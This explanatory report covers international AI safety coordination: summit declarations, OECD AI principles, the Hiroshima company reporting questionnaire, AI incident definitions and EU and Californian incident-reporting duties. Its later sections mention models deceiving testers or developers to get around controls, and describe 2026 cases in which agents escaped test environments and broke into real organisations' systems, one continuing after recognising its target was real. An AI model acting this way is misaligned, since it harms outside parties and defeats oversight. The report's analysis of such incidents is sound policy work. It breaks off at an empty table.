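# How intergovernmental bodies, research institutes and civil society contribute to international coordination on AI safety

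## What are these bodies, and what powers do they have?

International coordination on AI safety means governments, scientists and non-profit groups working together across borders to understand how advanced AI could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. He argued that individual countries cannot contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

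Coordination is difficult partly because companies in a few countries build the most capable models, while people in nearly every country use them. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Only national governments and the European Union have the authority to inspect a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) or to stop it from releasing a model, so other bodies must rely on requests.

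Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, meeting in Seoul in 2024, accepted a role in managing the risks of frontier models, but only "in our respective jurisdictions", according to the text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said at a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that smaller states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems that originate elsewhere but can still turn scientific findings into policy at home, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

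### Who they are and who pays them

An intergovernmental body is an organisation of states that acts on mandates its members give it. One example is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Its member governments fund it, and their representatives on its council appoint the secretary-general, currently Mathias Cormann, who answers to them. The United Nations, which has 193 members, works in a similar way, and neither body can do much that its members don't allow.

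An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The UK launched the first in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department, so the government funds it and chooses its leaders, and ministers answer to Parliament for what it does.

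That makes it a national agency, but its work matters internationally because a dangerous ability that testers in London find in an American model is present wherever people use that model, as is any weakness in its safeguards. The ministers in Seoul affirmed the "unique role" of such institutes in international cooperation and planned to share test datasets and write testing guidelines through them. Ten countries and the EU also agreed there to link their institutes, according to the UK Government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*. Their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

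Civil-society organisations are non-profit groups independent of governments and companies, such as campaigns, think tanks and evaluators. AI Safety Connect, which Nicolas Miailhe founded, brings officials, companies and researchers together twice a year, at the AI summit and the UN General Assembly. No state appoints its leaders. Its sponsors in New Delhi included the Minderoo Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and a venture firm whose founder, Eileen Donahoe, also moderated the policy panel. Groups like this answer to their boards and donors, so their funding can help explain why they put a subject on the agenda.

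### Soft law, binding law and standards

Most of what these organisations produce is soft law, which means agreed texts that set expectations but carry no legal duty or penalty. Binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce or, between states, obligations under a treaty. A standard is a technical specification for tasks such as running a test or documenting a system. Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

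The boundary between hard and soft law is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) described hard law as having binding obligations, precise wording, and a third party with the job of interpreting or applying them. They argued that law becomes softer as any of these features weakens, so a binding treaty can still be soft if its terms are vague or nobody has the job of applying it.

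The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi is soft in every respect. The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" things, and no one has the task of checking anything. Abbott and Snidal argued that governments often prefer softer arrangements, which have advantages of their own. In AI, the obvious advantage is that a government can sign before it knows what the technology will look like in two years.

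### What they use in place of command

The most basic resource these bodies have is information. The OECD tracks press reports of AI incidents and hazards around the world and keeps a database of national AI policies. The UN's scientific panel cited both in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, according to an OECD guide (2026).

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that openness about who would do what in a crisis could substantially improve coordination on AI safety without any legal commitment. Mengesha draws on experiments, designed with climate change in mind, in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a catastrophe. When players do not know where the danger threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among those who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. Mengesha thinks AI safety has the same structure,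 but results from a laboratory game may not carry over to rival AI companies. Mengesha also says companies resist spelling out in advance what would make them stop, because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

Agreed methods are another resource. Teo drew a comparison with aviation, where authorities set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research, testing and simulation. She wanted countries to develop AI tests together in a similar way, partly so that companies would not face different requirements in every market.

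The UN's advantage is its legitimacy, the general acceptance that a body may speak for those affected. A 2024 UN count covered seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none. A small group of countries can agree on a text quickly, but it has a weak claim to speak for the countries it left out.

These bodies also provide a meeting place. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Security Council, which has no direct authority over any of them. Much of the useful discussion happens in less public settings, so AI Safety Connect holds some of its sessions in private.

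Civil society relies most on public pressure, and the effect of that pressure is hard to trace. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Sixty-one signed it and two prominent governments refused, but the reasons those two gave had little to do with the campaign.

International organisations often combine these resources by working through others, a practice that Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, with Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl, named orchestration. Their chapter *Orchestration* (2015) defines it as enlisting voluntary intermediaries to influence a target that the organisation cannot or does not want to govern directly. The organisation offers the intermediaries ideas, recognition or material support but has no control over them. They take part because they want roughly the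 same thing. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with delegation, in which the party handing over a task keeps hard, contract-like control over whoever carries it out.

The OECD's public catalogue of AI safety tools is an example of working through intermediaries to influence a target group. The OECD put out an open call for open-source tools that test AI systems or make them safer, and it now lists them in the catalogue. The toolmakers are the intermediaries, and the developers who might use the tools are the target. The toolmakers gain visibility, and the OECD gains technical reach that its own staff could not supply. But the OECD cannot make toolmakers keep their tools up to date or make developers run them.

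Existing bodies fall well short of the full set of powers that scholars have proposed. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the proposals into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, norm-setting, policy coordination, enforcement and emergency response. Bodies already exist for scientific assessment, norm-setting and policy coordination. No global body enforces rules on frontier developers. There is no emergency centre yet either, though Cormann suggested in New Delhi that shared incident reporting could grow into one.

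### From the OECD Principles to the Security Council

Most of the existing texts come from a series of summits that began in 2023, each with a different host and a different emphasis.

- **May 2019, OECD Principles.** OECD members adopted a set of principles for trustworthy AI, to which about 50 countries now subscribe.
- **November 2023, Bletchley Park, UK.** The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, with both the United States and China among them. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government account for the UK Parliament also credits the summit with an expert report under Bengio, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report, and mentions the launch of the first AI safety institute in the run-up.
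- **May 2024, Seoul.** Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU the ministers' statement. China's name is on neither. The summit left behind the plan for a network of institutes and a set of voluntary safety commitments by companies.
- **February 2025, Paris.** Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, China included. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The signatories agreed to launch a public-interest AI platform and a network of observatories on AI and jobs.
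- **February 2026, New Delhi.** The Indian embassy's copy of the declaration names 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nolan counted 88 endorsers in all, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The United States, the UK and China all endorsed it. Companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages.
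- **July to September 2026, United Nations.** The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place, and the Security Council held its meeting on AI and international security.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement for largely different reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British spokesperson who complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions of national security. The United States reportedly objected that the text placed too much emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Adding more on global governance to satisfy Britain might well have strengthened the American objection.

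Safety, meanwhile, became a lower priority at the summits. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop proposals, in time for Paris, on the level at which a model's risks become severe. CSIS found that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents in Paris, although the declaration still asked for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" (quoted in DW, 2025). The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety", and its nearest section is about "secure and trusted AI". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

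Over the same period the number of endorsers roughly tripled, from 29 at Bletchley to about 90. This growth may partly explain why the statements lost content, as CSIS observed that the much larger attendance in Paris made consensus harder. The hosts also had different aims, with France seeking investment in its AI sector and India seeking wider access to the technology. A note at the top of the Paris text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

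### Who should do what

The fullest recent attempt to divide up the work is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led it, with a writing group drawn mainly from Beijing institutions. It is dated November 2025 and appeared as a preprint a year later. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese state backing, and the paper's criticism of export controls and "technological blockades" matches Beijing's position, but its list of roles is fairly conventional.

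| Actor | Role in the proposal | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | Make AI law, test and certify high-risk systems, monitor risks | Real but uneven; the EU has a comprehensive AI law, many states have little |
| International organisations | Host talks, lead on standards, help countries with less capacity, review whether states keep their commitments | Talks, principles and some assistance; the review exists only on paper |
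| Companies | Build in safety, assess risks, disclose them, accept audits | Published safety frameworks; no worldwide duty to accept an audit |
| Research institutions | Test frontier systems independently, forecast risks, advise regulators | Real, though testers often need the developer's cooperation |
| Civil society and the public | Scrutinise, campaign, educate | Real, with no formal power |

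The main things missing are ways to check and enforce commitments. The paper finds no effective way to verify commitments on AI safety, large gaps in the sharing of risk information, no dispute procedure with real authority, and slow progress on recognising one another's standards. It proposes regular public reviews of how well states and international organisations keep their promises, mandatory risk assessments by companies, and binding arbitration open to governments, companies, researchers and the public.

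They suggest that a UN platform run all this under a General Assembly mandate, with states granting it powers of implementation and oversight step by step through conventions. That would require the consent of the governments with the most to lose from it. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight of AI outright. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* draws a practical warning from the Global Partnership on AI, an earlier international initiative that merged into the OECD's work in 2024. Political ambition can launch a new body, but the administrative work of setting it up is a separate challenge, and the body has to find work that others are not already doing.

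## What does the OECD produce, and what do its reports on developers show?

The OECD produces a set of AI principles for governments and a questionnaire for companies about how they manage risk. The OECD (2026) describes the questionnaire as the only international framework in which organisations report on their efforts to make AI trustworthy. The answers are public, but the OECD doesn't check whether they are true.

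### How the OECD works on AI

Officials from the OECD's 38 member countries negotiate its AI texts in a working party under the committee for digital policy. The secretariat, a permanent staff in Paris, drafts the texts, gathers data and runs the OECD.AI website. Experts from companies, universities and non-profit groups advise on subjects such as accountability, computing capacity and the long-term future of AI, but governments make the decisions.

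Countries outside the OECD take part through the Global Partnership on AI, the initiative on which Brookings based its warning about new institutions. France and Canada led its creation in 2020 to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. The combined partnership kept the name after the 2024 merger, and non-OECD countries such as India and Brazil now participate on equal terms with OECD members. According to the OECD, the priorities its ministers have since set include live data on computing capacity, more analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and wider participation in the company questionnaire.

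### The AI Principles and the index

The AI Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which, unlike an OECD Decision, is not legally binding. A government that adheres to a Recommendation makes a political commitment to do its best to carry it out. The digital policy committee reports from time to time on adherents' progress, so a government that has done nothing may have to explain itself to the others.

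The 2019 text has five principles for anyone who develops or runs AI. AI should benefit people and the planet and respect human rights, privacy and the rule of law. People should be able to understand and challenge its results. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, and those who run them should be accountable. The text also has five recommendations for governments. They should invest in research, build up the data and computing that AI needs, adopt policies that let developers test and deploy systems, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

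Governments revised the text in 2024, largely because of generative AI. The most important addition for safety is that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The revision also covers misinformation, environmental sustainability, responsible business conduct and the need for governments to make their AI rules compatible with one another.

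None of this sets a testable threshold. Each government decides what harm is "undue", so two countries could follow the principle with different rules. This vagueness may have helped the text spread. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, and lawmakers in several places have borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system.

The OECD has designed the OECD.AI Index to measure how far countries have implemented the Recommendation. It has published the method and plans to release an interactive version towards the end of 2026. According to the OECD, the index combines comparable indicators on research, investment, innovation, talent, adoption and policy. Most of these categories concern the size and activity of a country's AI sector, so a country could score well while testing very little for safety.

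### The Hiroshima process, step by step

The company questionnaire began with the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and their digital ministers adopted its main texts that December, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by researchers mostly from Brookings and the Center for Democracy & Technology. One of those texts is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It has 11 actions, here in shortened form:

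1. Identify, assess and reduce risks before and during deployment.
2. Find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish systems' capabilities, limits, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with others.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
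7. Develop ways to authenticate content and identify what AI has generated.
8. Prioritise research on safety, security and risks to society.
9. Prioritise AI that helps with major global challenges.
10. Advance international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property.

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code, and the G7 called on the OECD to find a way to do this. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025. Several companies that later filled it in had helped to shape it. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the contributors, along with a few research bodies and non-profits.

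The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions under seven themes. The framework ties each theme to numbered actions in the code.

| Theme | Actions in the code | Questions | Example of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | How do you test whether a model is fit to leave development? |
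| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | How do you protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model? |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | Which test results do you publish? |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | How do you share information about incidents? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
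| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | How do you advance research on safety and security? |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | Do you support digital literacy? |

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could answer if it was based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or another country that adheres to the AI Principles. China is none of these, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could not take part.

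The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how reports are submitted, checked and published. The submitting organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and agrees to report again at least every 12 months. The secretariat then checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

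The OECD's only sanction is to remove an organisation from the brand page, which it may do if the organisation misses the yearly update, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that doesn't match its report. But nobody at the OECD is assigned to look for inaccuracies, so in practice a journalist, a researcher or a former employee would have to find one first.

### Who has reported

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025, nine of them Japanese and seven American. Bogen and colleagues found that 18 of the first 24 had at least 250 employees. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process* page by CAIDP, a civil-society group that supports the scheme.

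The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized firms. The new version separates model developers from application developers and deployers, so that each group can focus on the questions that apply to it. It also covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-box answers with free text, which makes the answers easier to count. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reports that 31 organisations submitted reports between June and September. Four more reports followed in November, none of them from a frontier developer.

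The number of reporting organisations rose from 25 to 31, with considerable turnover. According to the OECD's list, at least 15 of the 2025 reporters returned and nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, have not. French organisations went from none to nine and are now the largest national group, in the year when France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris. France appears to have recruited them, and the increase may not last under the next presidency.

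At the launch, the OECD named about 55 organisations that had promised to report under the new version, but only about 20 of them had done so by late November. The OECD first encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September for its next analysis, but it will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

The best-known model developers divide as follows.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
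|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Appears to have reported |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

Meta and Mistral AI are the odd cases, since both helped to design the questionnaire and neither has yet answered it.

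### What the reports contain

The OECD's main analysis so far, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers the first 20 reports. The answers were free text, so most of the findings are given in words such as "many" and "most" rather than numbers. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the OECD's site, many organisations use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. A small number are looking at security concerns related to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

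*Shaping trustworthy AI* (Perset, Gealy and Fialho Esposito, 2025) found that all of the first 19 organisations to report described several layers of protection, such as secure test environments, adjustments to the model and monitoring in use. Because they all reported this, it doesn't help a reader tell a careful developer from a careless one. Other practices differed more. Most organisations tell users when they are dealing with AI, but only a few large firms were leading on watermarks or cryptographic labels for AI-generated content. Openness about training data varied widely, and firms that sell to other businesses often gave safety information only to their clients.

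For AI agents there are now proper counts. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations in the second round build or deploy agents, from a handful of internal research agents at one end to agent features in thousands of product releases at the other. Of those 26:

- 20 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 (62%) describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's lifecycle.
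- 8 (31%) assess the whole system, including the tools, data and memory an agent can use and the other systems it connects to.

The last figure is probably the most important for safety. A model that behaves well when tested on its own can still do damage once it has access to a company's email or payments. One firm with fewer than ten employees reported that it examines what each AI tool can access and what it could do without human action, so a company doesn't need a large safety team to do this kind of assessment. The 18 organisations that did not describe a system-level assessment may still carry one out, since the reports include only what organisations chose to write down.

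These percentages also describe a mixed group of volunteers, not the AI industry, and frontier developers are a small minority of the group. The 31 organisations include a Korean preparatory school, a German consultancy that advises clients on AI, and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Each counts as much as OpenAI in a figure such as "77% manage agent risks".

### Following one answer to its source

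Anthropic's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. Its opening theme has eight questions on how an organisation identifies and evaluates risk. Anthropic answered one with "yes" and, for the other seven, referred readers to sections of its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its policies.

Anthropic answers the first question, on how it classifies risks, by referring to a section called "Risk Identification". There, it says it works to identify a wide range of risks and refers to its Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic ones. Under that policy, the company promises additional safeguards when its models reach certain capability thresholds. It also says the policy will change as its understanding of the risks improves. A reader who follows these references is two documents away from the OECD's site and has not yet seen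 any test results.

Readers can fairly conclude that Anthropic has a written policy with thresholds, that it presents this policy as part of how it meets the G7 code, and that it has vouched for the accuracy of its answers. They can also check at least one of its claims. Under the third theme, the OECD listed several kinds of information, including the results of safety evaluations and red teaming. Anthropic replied that all of it was in its public documentation and linked to the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where readers can look for those results.

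The answers don't show whether the tests were good enough, whether a bad result ever delayed a release or whether staff followed the policy under commercial pressure. The answers can also change after a report is published, because they link to web pages that the company can edit at any time.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) takes another approach to the same question. It explains in the answer itself that the company tracks several categories of risk and scores its models on each, and that a "High" capability score requires safeguards. This answer is easier to use, but the scale comes from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The OECD asked each company how it classifies risk without offering a common scale, so a reader comparing the two reports can tell that both companies have thresholds, but not whose are stricter.

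Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of large models wrote at length about governance but relied on documents they had published themselves, while others used the report mainly as a list of links. The researchers suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which could say the most, may give less detail than smaller ones.

### Is voluntary reporting worth having?

Supporters of the scheme argue that it costs little, lets outsiders compare companies and helps companies learn from one another. The evidence that it allows comparison is weak so far. Bogen and colleagues found that reports in the first round ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Few gave numbers such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did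 from what they planned. This was partly because many of the questions took the form "Does your organisation do X?", which invited a general answer.

Version 2.0 is partly a response to this criticism. Tick boxes give every organisation the same options, and the separate roles should reduce confusion over whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. The tick boxes could also make thin reporting easier, since ticking a box takes less effort than describing a practice. How informative the reports are will depend largely on how much organisations write in the free text beside the boxes. Bogen and colleagues also recommended adding quantitative measures and having organisations answer in the report itself and briefly explain any links.

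There is better evidence that reporting is useful inside companies. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations, mostly people who had drafted the answers. Many said that preparing the report had made departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. The interviewees had reason to think well of their own work, and the other eight organisations, including Anthropic, did not take part. Still, the benefit is plausible, particularly for a firm that had never written its practices down.

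The amount of work that reporting takes varies. Some interviewees mainly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to gather new material, and several Japanese companies found the internal coordination hard. Reporting takes little work for a frontier developer that already publishes system cards, but for the same reason the public may learn little that is new from its report.

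Self-selection is a harder problem for the OECD to solve, because organisations that expect to look good have the most reason to volunteer. The OECD has responded by recruiting more widely. At the launch of version 2.0, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said the streamlined process would help smaller firms in particular. Japan and its partners have also gathered a group of 57 countries that support the Hiroshima process. More participants would give a fuller picture of ordinary AI users, but for the most dangerous systems, reports from Meta and xAI would matter more than reports from many more small firms.

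The OECD's position on unverified claims is that the scheme was never meant to certify anyone. Ema and colleagues suggest leaving external audits to separate mechanisms. A practical reason is that some participants objected strongly when shown a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo. According to the summary on the OECD's site, the companies argued that rankings could penalise honesty and deter participation. A company that admits to a weakness would score below one that keeps quiet about it.

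The worry about ranking unverified answers is reasonable, but it is also convenient for companies with weak practices. Bogen and colleagues point out that firms may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps, and that firms with strong practices have less reason to take part if outsiders can't tell them from weaker ones. Independently checking even a small sample of reports would ease both problems, because it would make false claims riskier and honest ones more valuable. It would also require money, technical staff and access to company records, and some organisations might stop taking part.

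Cormann, the secretary-general, has asked for more than developers' own accounts of their work. In New Delhi he said that trust depends on "objective evidence" and that developers should occasionally pause to "test, monitor, audit, share information", according to Digital Watch's transcript. The questionnaire helps developers share information, but it doesn't give the OECD a way to carry out tests or audits.

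Companies also face no penalty for not reporting. The OECD offers recognition to those that do, but recognition is worth little if customers and investors haven't heard of the scheme. About half of the 110 people in the AI community who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues knew of the scheme but didn't know it in detail. One company representative in the Japanese study thought companies would have a strong reason to write the reports if large investors came to value them.

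## How are AI incidents defined and reported across borders?

Companies use the Hiroshima questionnaire to describe once a year how they handle incidents, but it isn't a channel for reporting incidents as they happen. To report those, governments need somewhere to send reports and an agreement on which events count.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024 after more than 18 months of discussion among experts and officials, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

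- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss

A serious incident involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A disaster is a serious incident that also disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so.

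*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" more broadly than the OECD does, for events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes what the OECD calls hazards. Two databases using these different definitions could therefore hold the same events but have very different incident counts.

The OECD's wording clearly covers a near miss inside a laboratory, such as an agent that reaches the internet from a test that should have been sealed off but is stopped before it touches anyone else's systems. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards and count development as well as use, so this case would be a hazard even though the model was never on sale.

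A model that deceives a tester without causing harm is harder to classify. It isn't an incident, and whether it is a hazard depends on the word "plausibly", for which the OECD sets no probability. One reader could argue that a model able to hide a dangerous ability might go on sale with too few safeguards. Another could reply that the tester caught the deception in a test designed to elicit it, and that no harm would have followed. The definition allows both readings, which is a weakness because deception in tests is among the behaviours that most worry safety researchers.

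The definition clearly covers criminal misuse, since "use" includes intentional misuse. The OECD's example, in *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, is a woman deceived by a scammer posing as Brad Pitt. Her financial loss makes it an incident. If she had seen through the scam at once, it would have been a hazard. But because the harm can be indirect, a fraud in which AI only helped to write an email might also qualify. A count that includes such cases will grow as criminals use AI for more of their routine work.

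### How the OECD finds incidents in the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public database built from press coverage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out how an event gets into it:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one event. The OECD retrieves the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
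2. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, using a summary of each.
3. The models then classify the individual articles. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, even if the summary pointed to an incident.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity, using three articles from prominent outlets.
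5. The system compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the database, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD gives the daily yield as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and about 30 in another.

The method is inexpensive and covers many countries, but it finds only events that journalists cover. It omits near misses known only inside a company, confidential reports to regulators and small, unreported harms. The OECD acknowledges that the database holds only a subset of events and doesn't verify the stories. The published method also relies entirely on OpenAI's models for sorting, which creates a possible conflict of interest when an event concerns OpenAI, though nothing suggests that this has skewed the results.

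For the same reason, the numbers are a poor measure of how much harm AI causes. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks changes in each theme's share. A growing share for cyberattacks could mean that attacks have increased or that editors have become more interested in them.

### What the common reporting framework asks for

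To get beyond the news, the OECD has designed a standard form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible questions from four existing systems and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was related to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from hazard to disaster
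- the type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional on the form. It is meant for anyone to use, and a victim often doesn't know which system was responsible. But a developer could also submit a valid report without naming its model.

The form also suits products better than experiments. Its question about how widely a system is used offers choices from a pilot project to deployment across several countries, so someone reporting on an unreleased model would have to pick "other".

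Perset and colleagues intend the framework to complement national rules, so it has no deadline or penalty. A government can adopt the format and make more of its questions compulsory. The OECD plans to let people submit reports directly to its monitor but is still developing that process.

### Mandatory reporting in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. In its draft guidance on that article, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the leading frontier models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (the Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

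The California law SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives the deadlines, and the law firm O'Melveny describes the penalties.

| | OECD framework | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, once submissions open | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; the public may also report |
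| Deadline | None | Without undue delay; the EU's code of practice sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Near misses | Covered, as hazards | No clear duty | Mostly not covered |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

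Most of what SB 53 covers involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but may cover the same behavior during ordinary work inside the company. This criterion is more precise than the OECD's "plausibly", although a company still has to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has risen.

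Neither law does much to get information to other countries. Under the California Legislature's text, state officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the text doesn't mention foreign governments or international bodies as recipients. The public can't request the reports, and CalMatters (2025) notes that copies sent to lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary.

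### The 2026 breakouts

These arrangements faced their first large test in 2026. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, OECD, 2026) describes how agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of test environments. Some then accessed other organisations' systems. In the most serious known case, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test.

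Anthropic's cases, by contrast, arose from a misconfigured test environment that gave its models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but in another case an older model recognised this and continued.

The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Those from August onwards come mostly from press reports.

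| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
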